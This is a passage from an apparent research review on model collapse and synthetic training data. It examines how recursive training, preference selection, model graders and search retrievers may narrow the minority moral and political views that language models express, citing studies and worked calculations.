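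For *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 publications on model collapse and found eight definitions. Under three of them, collapse means that average error rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four others concern the shape of the distribution, and count it as collapse when the spread shrinks to nothing, clusters merge or disappear, the tail disappears, or the model starts producing things that the real data never contained. Under the last, collapse means that extra data helps less than extra real data would.

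The same experiment can therefore count as a collapse or as a success. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on its own output while keeping the real photographs. A standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau in the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

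Definitions can also shift within a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues show that in Shumailov's theorem about bell curves, the distance from the original distribution grows because the mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. Their argument about the language-model experiment is less convincing. They infer that the tails were not lost because perplexity rose and then levelled off, but the later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, which is what we would expect if the tails were thinning.

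Schaeffer and colleagues also object that some of the research is unrealistic. They say that developers use more computing power, more data and better filters with each model, and keep the human text they already have. The gravest forecasts come from experiments that break these conditions, especially by deleting the old data. Some reassuring results also rest on unrealistic assumptions. For instance, Bertrand and colleagues' guarantee of stability assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model that a developer has retrained in this way.

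They also estimate how long collapse would take if chance alone removed rare items. The expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect. That is a good answer to fears of total collapse, but it leaves out sharpening and the possibility that few texts deal with a given moral question.

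Other researchers are less confident that keeping human text prevents collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, after which recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. By contrast, Fu et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, report that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in the transformer setting they analyse.

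These results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers define collapse differently. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model with one trained on clean data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit. In the regression example, error settles at 1.64 times its first value, which counts as collapse under the strictest definition but not under Gerstgrasser's. The claim that collapse is irreversible is harder to defend, because it holds only if no new human text enters the training loop.

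### What a stable average can hide

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model still represents rare views. Suppose a model halves the share of "only if asked", from 1% to 0.5%, and divides the difference between the other two answers in proportion to their shares. Its average loss on human answers to the doctor question rises by only 0.002 per answer. If the share falls a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the loss rises by about 0.036. That is less than 0.001 per token for a 50-token answer, and only on texts about this one question. By comparison, the gap between the first and fourth GPT-2 models under accumulation was about 0.07 per token. A finite loss does rule out a probability of zero for any held-out text, because that would make the loss infinite.

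The low-temperature row of the table shows the problem in an experiment. At a temperature of 0.3, an answer with a 1% share would appear about three times in ten million, if we again treat whole answers as single units. Text sampled this way must have lost many rare continuations. Yet under accumulation the fourth model's loss was 1.75, close to the 1.74 at a temperature of 1, because the original stories were still in the training set and the model could still predict them. The loss measures how well a model predicts other people's text, and a model can do this well while rarely writing the less common kinds of text itself.

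Gerstgrasser and colleagues found such a gap in image generators trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the generators ended up producing a single type of face. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. When the researchers gave the same model real photographs to reconstruct, it reproduced glasses and hats accurately. They suggest that the model can still draw these details but rarely generates them.

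Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the worry about minority views. A language model in the same condition could still explain the "only if asked" view but would rarely produce it unprompted, and the next model would learn mainly from that unprompted output. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment tested images of faces rather than opinions, and the researchers judged from sample pictures that glasses were missing, without reporting a count.

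Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the average error over all real data, from tail risk, the error on rare cases, and point out that tail risk can get worse while population risk stays stable. They predict that population risk will not grow catastrophically, but that "Real tail data and modes will be lost". They do not know how much will be lost or how fast, and they expect the harm to fall disproportionately on subgroups. They know of no work that connects measures other than population risk to the choice between replacement and accumulation. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, also call for diagnostics that detect losses of diversity that average quality measures miss.

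### How far a minority view would shrink

A simple calculation illustrates what human text can and can't do. The numbers are invented, so the results are not estimates for any real model.

Let *a* be the human share of each training set, and let *p* be the share of human texts that express the minority view. Suppose that models reproduce the view at *k* times its share in their training data. If the view's share in one generation's training mix is *m*, its share in the next is *ap* + (1 − *a*)*km*. The share stops changing when these two values are equal, which gives

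*m* = *ap* / (1 − (1 − *a*)*k*).

For a view that 1% of human texts express, with *k* = 0.5, the shares settle as follows.

| Human share of training set | View's share in the training mix | View's share in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 76% | 0.86% | 0.43% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 0.18% | 0.09% |

The view never disappears from the training mix, because its share there can't fall below *ap*. But with 10% human text, that share falls from 1% to 0.55% in one generation and to about 0.2% in five. Recursion causes only part of the loss. A model trained only on human text would already give the view in just 0.5% of its answers, and at a human share of 76%, recursion lowers this only to 0.43%.

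The result depends heavily on *k*. If models reproduced the view faithfully (*k* = 1), its share would stay at 1% for any share of human text above zero. If sampling removed the view completely (*k* = 0), the training mix would still contain it, but no model would express it. In practice *k* would fall as the view became rarer, because low-temperature sampling cuts rarer answers by a larger factor.

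The calculation assumes that people supply new text in every round, or that developers reweight the old text to keep its share constant. Under pure accumulation, with one batch of human text and an equal batch from each model, the human share keeps falling. With *k* = 0.5, the view's share of the pool would be about 0.35% after nine models and 0.11% after 99, and it would keep falling towards zero. This decline is far slower than under replacement, where the view's share would be 0.002% after nine models.

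This is consistent with the regression result, in which accumulation puts a ceiling on error, because the noise in the regression is random. Errors from different rounds partly cancel, and their contributions add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which has a limit. Sharpening pushes in the same direction every round, so its contributions add up roughly as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which has no limit. A proof that accumulation controls random error therefore doesn't show that it controls a consistent bias against rare answers.

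Some experimental evidence suggests that a constant supply of fresh data is protective. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, with a fixed proportion α of fresh real data in each round. They show that when errors are small, an error shrinks to (1 − α)^(2*m*) of its original size after *m* generations. After five generations, about 0.1% of it remains if half the data is fresh, but 35% if a tenth is. In a test on artificial data over 20 generations, the distribution stayed stable with 90% fresh data, changed moderately with 50%, and collapsed with 10%.

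In that test, though, the distribution spread out instead of narrowing. Fresh data seems to limit drift in any direction. But Khelifa and colleagues also prove that the gap can't close while each generation keeps making its own errors, so some drift remains. All of this assumes that *p* stays fixed. If people adopted the models' answers, human text would also contain fewer minority views, which would lower the floor.

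### How much human text is left?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that models wrote or revised text on about 24% of web pages. As a rough starting point, the 76% row of the table shows the result if training data had the same composition. Estimates like this 24% depend on how often detectors err. Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If the true share is 24%, it flags about 23% of all pages. Because we know the error rates, we can calculate the true share from the flagged share.

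But researchers have to measure those rates on sample texts, which may differ from the web. If newer models or light human editing lowered the detector's catch rate to 70% without anyone noticing, the corrected estimate would be about 18.5%, well below the true 24%. If the detector wrongly flagged 6% of human pages instead of 2%, the estimate would be about 27%. Comparing two detectors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

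The human share of text on the pages where rare views appear also matters more than the average for the whole web. Visokay and colleagues found the most model-written text on poorly connected sites. If small communities publish mostly on such sites, the human share could be lowest where their views are recorded.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of text from before the web filled with model output, so nobody needs to rescue that text now. These archives safeguard views that people had published by then, but not views that emerge later or those of communities that come online later, because their texts arrive mixed with model output.

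Deliberately adding synthetic data can lower the human share much further than model-generated text on the web does. Synthetic text made up about 45% of the K2-Horizon corpus and 80% of Solar Open's mid-training data. In the illustration, human shares of 55% and 20% would reduce the 1% view to 0.71% and 0.33% of the training mix. But much of K2-Horizon's synthetic text is mathematics and code, where the doctor question never comes up, so the human share of text on moral questions may be much higher than these overall shares.

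Developers can also use synthetic data to try to counter the narrowing. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a framework for generating such data, cites Nemotron-Personas-USA, a collection of invented people meant to match real-world distributions. If a developer asked a model to write in the voices of many different people, its output might include rare views more often. In the illustration, a *k* of 1.5 with half human text would raise the 1% view to 2%. But matching a population's ages and occupations doesn't guarantee a match with its moral views, since the model still generates those views.

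Text that developers pay people to write may not be human either. Wu and colleagues cite work by Veselovsky and colleagues as evidence that annotations from crowd workers, who do small online tasks, now include synthetic data. A worker who earns a fixed fee per task has a reason to let a chatbot do it. Suppose a developer believes people wrote half of a training set, but models wrote 40% of that half. The true human share is then 30%, and the minority view settles at 0.46% of the mix instead of 0.67%. The developer would have no reason to suspect this, because the records would still list the text as human.

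Contaminated annotation may matter more than its volume suggests, because developers buy human annotation largely to check or correct models. They could then mistake a model's own habits for independent human judgment. It is unknown how often this happens in the data used to build current models.

### What the progress of frontier models shows

Frontier models have continued to improve while the web has filled with model-written text and developers have added more of it to the training data themselves. This is strong evidence against the prediction that synthetic data would soon make new models useless. It is also what we would expect from the accumulation experiments.

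The continued improvement of language models doesn't show that synthetic data is harmless, even for quality, because training data and computing power grew at the same time. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion training tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. To find out whether synthetic text held these models back, we would have to compare them with models trained with the same resources on only human text.

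Progress is even weaker evidence about rare views, because most tests of ability have right answers, and sharpening often helps with those. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a mathematics problem 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises its score to about 69%. The same setting almost eliminates "only if asked" from answers to the doctor question, but a developer who looked only at test scores would see an improvement.

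## What happens when raters and filters choose which outputs are kept?

Preference selection means keeping or reinforcing the outputs that raters, users or filters prefer. Chance can raise or lower a view's share from one generation to the next, but a fixed preference pushes it in the same direction every time. The direction depends on what the selectors prefer. Low-temperature sampling always favours common answers, but raters who liked the conditional answer to the doctor question could make it more common. If raters lean even slightly towards the majority answer, the minority answers' share shrinks quickly, and a larger sample does not slow the loss.

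### One round of preference training

In preference training, developers try to raise a model's reward, a score that estimates how much raters would like an answer, without letting the model move too far from where it started. The ideal result has a simple form, which Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*:

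new probability of *x* ∝ old probability of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

Here *x* is a possible answer and *r*(*x*) is its reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we rescale the results to sum to one. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in reward into ratios between probabilities. Developers choose β (beta), which sets the penalty for moving away from the old model. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

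Suppose the two minority answers to the doctor question together make up 10% of answers, and raters give "never" a reward one point higher than either of them. The combined minority share after one round depends on β.

| β | "Never" gains on the minority answers by a factor of | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.2% |

Selecting outputs by reward changes the shares of different views only if answers expressing some views earn higher rewards than others. For example, a reward for clear writing doesn't change the shares if the answers on every side are equally clear, but it lowers the share of views whose answers tend to be less clear. No reward can bring back an answer whose probability has reached zero.

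Real training only approximates this formula, but preference-tuned models do concentrate their output. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models such as Llama 2 with their preference-tuned versions. When a tuned model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the figure for base models stayed well below 0.7. The researchers also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, about a quarter of a tuned model's answers to the same prompt shared a passage roughly a sentence long. The comparison concerns wording rather than views, and it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training because the tuned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The models are also old.

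### How a mild preference compounds

Now suppose raters choose which answers the next model learns from. They compare two randomly drawn answers to the doctor question and keep one. When one is "never" and the other is a minority answer, they keep "never" 60% of the time. If the minority share is *m*, both answers are minority answers with probability *m*², and the pair is mixed with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). Raters keep the minority answer in 40% of mixed pairs, so the next minority share is *m*² + 0.8*m*(1 − *m*).

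| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share | 10% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

After ten rounds the share is 1.2%. The chance that two random answers differ falls by more than half in four rounds. With 1,000 answers per generation, drift alone would take about 693 generations to halve it.

In small samples, chance can still matter more than selection. Selection removes 1.8 percentage points from a 10% share in the first round, whether there are 100 answers or 100,000. Chance typically moves that share up or down by about 3 points in one round with 100 answers, and by about 0.1 points with 100,000.

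A 60% preference can also mean that a large minority of raters consistently disagrees. If 60% of raters always choose "never" and 40% always choose a minority answer, mixed pairs split 60–40 as before, and the minority answers dwindle towards zero even though four in ten raters agree with them.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. A user chooses one to enlarge, and only the enlarged pictures enter a data set called JourneyDB. In their model, a generator produces *K* outputs, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is the output's reward, and the next generator trains only on the picks. They assume that each new generator learns the distribution of picks perfectly, that the reward has an upper limit, and that users' preferences stay fixed.

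Under these assumptions, the average of exp(*r*) rises in every round until it reaches the highest value available at the start. Each rise is at least (*K* − 1)/*K* times the variance of exp(*r*), divided by that highest value. The average can therefore rise quickly while outputs differ a lot in reward, and it slows as their rewards become similar. The variance of the reward eventually falls to zero.

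Variance in reward can disappear while several views remain, because all the outputs with the highest reward are kept, in their original proportions relative to one another. If raters liked "never" and "if kind" equally and disliked the conditional answer, the first two would remain at about 91% and 9% and the third would disappear. The outputs become completely uniform only if raters have a single favourite.

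Selection is stronger when raters choose among more answers. In the doctor example, one round lowers the minority share from 10% to 8.2% when raters choose between two answers, to 7.5% when they choose among four, and to 6.9% as the number of options grows without limit. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in that limit, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of preference training with β = 1/*t*, so five rounds of mild selection would equal one round with β = 0.2.

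They illustrated the theorem with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 using simulated choices that favoured images a classifier judged likely to be airplanes. The model eventually produced almost nothing but airplanes.

### Whether the old data still protects

Mixing in real data prevents this collapse, but the preference still has an effect. Suppose half of each training set is human text in which 10% of answers are minority answers, and the other half is selected model output. The minority share settles at 8.5%, or at 3.7% if only a tenth of the set is human text. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward stays above its starting level in such a mixture, so the original distribution is no longer stable. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from that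 distribution, provided that the ratio of curated output to real data is below 1/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options users choose among. With four options, curated output must make up less than a quarter of the mixture for this guarantee to hold.

That result relies on a constant share of real data, which accumulation does not provide. Kazdan and colleagues found that, without selection, accumulation still keeps the spread of a bell curve close to its original value. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, add a step that keeps only the generated points closest to a target. They prove that the average then moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though nobody deletes any data.

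The variance falls quickly at first and then slowly, in proportion to a negative power of the number of rounds. If the exponent were −0.5, for example, the variance would halve each time the number of rounds quadrupled. The proof assumes that the model starts close enough to a single target to converge on it, so it doesn't cover raters who favour different targets. It does show that accumulation alone cannot offset a consistent bias in selection.

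### Raters, users and quality filters

The outcome depends on the opinions of the people who choose the outputs, and these people may differ greatly from the wider public. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of generated images rated by people. According to that documentation, the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Companies that hire raters can choose whom to recruit, but they have less control over which users rate or repost an output, and some users may try to manipulate the process. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image experiments in which adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from this manipulation.

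Users' preferences may also change in response to the outputs they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this by moving users' tastes part of the way towards the model's average output after each round. The users' initial favourite comes to dominate if their tastes stay fixed, but when tastes change, any output can dominate if it starts with a large enough lead, because users come to like what they see most often. The paper proves this only for an output that starts as more than three quarters of what the model produces, and only if users' tastes start close to it, though a smaller lead might also be enough. If each round's training data includes enough fixed reference data, the system reaches the same final state wherever it starts.

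Quality filters can favour some groups without any rule that mentions them. In a second CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The ten classes still grew more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some of them. The classes stayed roughly equal when the researchers used twice as much real data as selected data. A filter that scored moral arguments for clarity could similarly favour positions with familiar arguments.

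The same problem arises when developers judge quality by comparing outputs with a set of good examples. Qiao and colleagues describe hospitals and banks that can't share their records and so check synthetic data against their own. A filter based on few examples of a rare group can misclassify that group's members as errors. In an extreme test, the researchers used only airplane images as the reference set, and the variety of images in the training set fell rapidly.

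### Models that grade other models

Developers increasingly use models to rank outputs, so it matters whether those models prefer model-written text. Laurito and colleagues (2025) compared human and model versions of text for 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had one human-written version and one from each of five models, and the same five models then chose between the human version and a model's version. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

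Żatuchin also tested whether the models favoured their own writing in particular. On average, they chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each text's general appeal and each grader's general leanings. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so a small bias is possible, but it would be much smaller than the shared preference for model-written text.

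Other studies do find that graders prefer their own output when all the candidates come from models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a smaller and less consistent effect. It compared the win rates that judges gave smaller models from their own family with the rates other judges gave those models. Two judges were more favourable to their own family, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and a third was 2.8 points less favourable. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the bias was weaker in larger models.

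A developer can reduce these individual biases by having several different models vote, as the story-feedback researchers did, but voting does not correct a bias that all the models share. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that graders give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If this holds generally, selection by models would act much like sharpening, because an unusual argument in unusual language would tend to score badly.

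None of these experiments tested moral views. In Laurito's study, the human and model versions described the same item, so a preference for one doesn't show which opinions a grader would reward. But a preference for a style can still reduce how often a view appears in the texts that are kept. Suppose 10% of human texts on the doctor question give a minority answer, but only 5% of model-written ones do. Picking one text at random from each pair of human and model texts gives a minority share of 7.5%. A grader that picks the model's text 80% of the time lowers this to 6%, even if its choices don't depend on the views expressed.

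### Search systems that rank model-written text higher

Retrievers, the programs that find and rank relevant passages for search engines and chatbots, also influence which texts people read and chatbots use. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with model-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained on examples labelled relevant or irrelevant favoured the model-written versions in nearly every collection. Results for the other eight were mixed.

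Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also trace the preference to training. They tested the retriever Contriever on questions about scientific claims. Before it was trained on labelled examples, its top result was a relevant human-written passage for 27.7% of queries and a relevant model-written one for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. The labelled examples came from MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and passages, so many retrievers may have acquired the same preference.

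The two teams disagree about the cause of the bias. Huang and colleagues found that both model-written passages and passages labelled relevant were more predictable than others, so a retriever could learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. But the link between predictability and a retriever's scores was very weak, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability from inside the trained retrievers and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing training examples more carefully, and also by removing part of the retrievers' internal representation of each text.

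### Selection that widens the range

Selection can also protect variety if the selectors reward it. Qiao and colleagues gave ten parties different sets of real images, most of them unrepresentative, and let all ten score every generated image without sharing their data. Under their scoring rule, once the selection contains many images that suit one party, another such image adds little. After ten rounds, they measured recall, the proportion of the real images' variety that the generated images cover.

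| How images were selected | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the average of a local reference set | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Scores from all ten parties | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Selecting images using scores from all ten parties gave the best recall in every case and higher image quality than random selection. Even scoring images against a skewed reference set did better than random selection on two of the three collections, so a biased filter does not always reduce variety.

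The doctor question shows why diminishing returns help. Suppose we must keep 100 of 1,000 answers, and each answer earns a point from the camp that agrees with it. If we weight the camps by size, at 0.9 and 0.1, and add up the points, the total is highest when we keep 100 copies of "never". If we instead take the logarithm of one plus each camp's points before weighting them, the best selection has about 91 majority answers and 9 minority ones. With equal weights, the best selection would have 50 of each, which preserves the minority view but greatly overstates how common it is.

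Developers can also correct for selection by adjusting the reference data they add. Wei and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses the content and amount of that data so that the system settles at a required level of diversity at the lowest cost. In the doctor example with half human text, raising the minority share of that text from 10% to 11.8% would keep the minority share of the model's answers at 10%. To find that figure, a developer would have to measure how strongly the raters favour "never", and measure it again whenever the raters or their tastes changed.

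## How narrow are the values that current models express?

A feedback loop between models and people starts with what one generation of models produces. On questions that divide people, models' usual answers cover a considerably narrower range than people's, and much of this narrowing happens in post-training. But the factual claims in models' answers have become more varied in recent years. How narrow a model looks also depends a lot on how researchers question it.

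### Comparing models with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. They built a test, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research opinion polls. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option, left out refusals, and treated the remaining probabilities as the model's distribution of opinions.

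Their alignment score measures how closely two such distributions match. They number the options in order and calculate the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, weighting each share of answers by the number of steps it moves. They divide this by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions.

Suppose we order the answers to the doctor question as "never", "only if asked" and "if kind", and a model always answers "never". To match the human shares of 90%, 1% and 9%, we would have to move 1% of its answers by one step and 9% by two, a distance of 0.19 out of a possible 2. The model scores 0.905 even though it never expresses either minority view. If it omitted only the "only if asked" answer, it would score about 0.995. A low score is therefore a sign of serious mismatch, but a model can score high whether or not it expresses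 rare views.

The models' scores were low. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
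| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model was closest to liberals and people with high incomes, but only because its match with them had worsened less than its match with other groups. It usually put more than 99% of the probability on one answer, and it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues then sharpened the human distributions so that each group's most common answer dominated. The model resembled these exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates more than the real groups. Its answers had shifted on average and also become less varied.

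Tuning did not always have this effect. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, scoring 0.804 for moderates. The nine models also differed in size, data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

All nine models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, Mormons, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. OpenAI's paper on instruction-following reported almost no labelers over 65, which might explain why the tuned models matched that group poorly. But base models, which had no labelers, also matched older people poorly, possibly because older people write less of the text that models learn from.

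Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a target population does. The paper is often cited for the finding that post-training makes models less pluralistic in this sense. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites it as showing that post-training strengthens models' tendency to reflect a small, privileged group, and lists it among several studies that name post-training as the main cause of flattened output.

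Later work raised a problem with reading opinions from a model's probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for heads and tails were badly off, but the models could state the right percentages in words. The researchers then asked models to match the opinions of particular groups on politics, culture and books, and measured the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to agree with the group's.

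| How GPT-4 expressed the distribution | Share that would have to change |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer options | 55% |
| A run of 30 simulated answers | 28% |
| Percentages stated in words | 23% |
| For comparison: equal shares for every option | 36% |

Measured by the usual method, GPT-4's estimates were less accurate than an equal split across the options. When it stated percentages, its estimates were clearly more accurate than an equal split, though they still assigned nearly a quarter of the answers to the wrong options. Models therefore contain more information about minority opinion than their answers show, but a later model trained on those answers would learn mainly from what they contain.

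### Verdicts on real dilemmas

Poll questions are short and mostly about public affairs. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) instead used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The tested models had probably seen the forum in training, so the researchers had a model retell each post in neutral language so that they wouldn't recognise the source. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that the same model never traced back to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments (about 32 per dilemma), and each judgment included a verdict and a reason. Ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had.

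Among single models, OpenAI's came closest to people. On average, the share of their verdicts calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 25 percentage points. The match was good where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the gap grew to about 34 points, and the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

A model could agree closely with people on the easy cases by always giving the majority verdict. It would be at most 10 points off when at least 90% of people agreed, but 50 points off when they were evenly split. The observed gap of 34 points means that the models varied their verdicts somewhat, but far less than people did. Chance accounts for part of the gap, since two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average.

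The gap also depended on sampling temperature. For GPT-4o mini, it averaged 34 points across all dilemmas at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and 25 points at a temperature of 1. Sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't sharpen a model's probabilities, so the gap that remains there must come from the models themselves.

The models' reasons were narrower than their verdicts. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in each reason and grouped them into 60 kinds. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% of mentions by people. If all 60 had been equally common, any ten would have made up about 17%. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

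Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but models relied far more heavily on the values that people also mention most, and made little use of the rest. The difference was smaller within single dilemmas, where the variety of values averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps people appeal to different values in different situations, while models appeal to autonomy and care regardless of the situation.

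The comparison has some weaknesses. People responded to the original posts, but models responded to retellings, which may have left out details that prompted some of the more unusual reasons. The commenters were also a self-selected group, so matching them would not mean matching the public. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer new. Still, the comparison is the most direct evidence so far that models express a narrower range of moral values than people do, because it uses people's own dilemmas and the reasons given in response.

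### What post-training promotes and removes

Peter and colleagues tracked individual topics because a drop in a diversity score doesn't show which ideas have become rarer. They asked base and post-trained versions of eight families of open models for the best solution to the climate crisis, repeating each of 64 wordings 50 times, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics.

Renewable energy gained the most, with odds of appearing about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in the smaller base versions. An increase of that size would raise a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common.

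A second test, on poverty and homelessness, gave a similar result. Post-training multiplied the odds of universal basic income by about 27 and those of retraining workers by about 11. It divided the odds of landlord reform by about 22 and those of pension reform by about 27. Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as a preference for technical solutions over social and political change. Basic income doesn't fit that description well because it would be a large political change, so post-training may favour widely discussed proposals rather than technical ones.

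Some of the narrowing is a reasonable response to the prompt. A request for the best solution in one sentence is likely to produce the most widely accepted answer, and some of the extra variety in a base model's answers may be poor suggestions. Peter and colleagues filtered out irrelevant text, but they did not compare the models with people.

The topics that models rarely mentioned also changed over time. Small versions of newer commercial models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the older open models did, but mentioned alternative economic systems even less. A topic that is rare in one generation can therefore become more common in the next.

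If effects of this size applied to a minority moral view, the view would be much rarer than in the earlier illustration of a mixed training set. That illustration assumed that models reproduce a minority view at half its share of the training data. With a 22-fold reduction, they would reproduce it at about a twentieth of its share. If half the training text were written by people, a view found in 1% of human texts would then settle at about 0.5% of the training mix and 0.02% of the model's answers. This comparison is rough because Peter and colleagues measured the change from base models, not from the training data.

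Other work suggests that post-training makes models less like people in general. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the base models became better at this task, but the gap between them and their post-trained versions grew.

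Some evidence points the other way. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) put yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence to Llama 2, five times each. The base model mostly argued for one side, while the post-trained chat model mostly presented both. The chat model's answers were more alike, but each contained more. Similarly, a model that described all three positions whenever it was asked the doctor question would show no variety between answers, yet every user would read about the 1% view. If its answers then became training text, that view might even become more common, though the text would describe it without defending it.

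Some of the lost variety may also have been worthless. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models produced more diverse outputs than other models when the researchers counted only high-quality outputs. Whether this result applies to moral views depends on who judges quality. The paper also cites a finding by Verine and colleagues that raising the sampling temperature can't restore diversity lost in training.

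### The growing variety of factual claims

The strongest evidence against a steady narrowing concerns what models say about the world. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 human-written prompts. They split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

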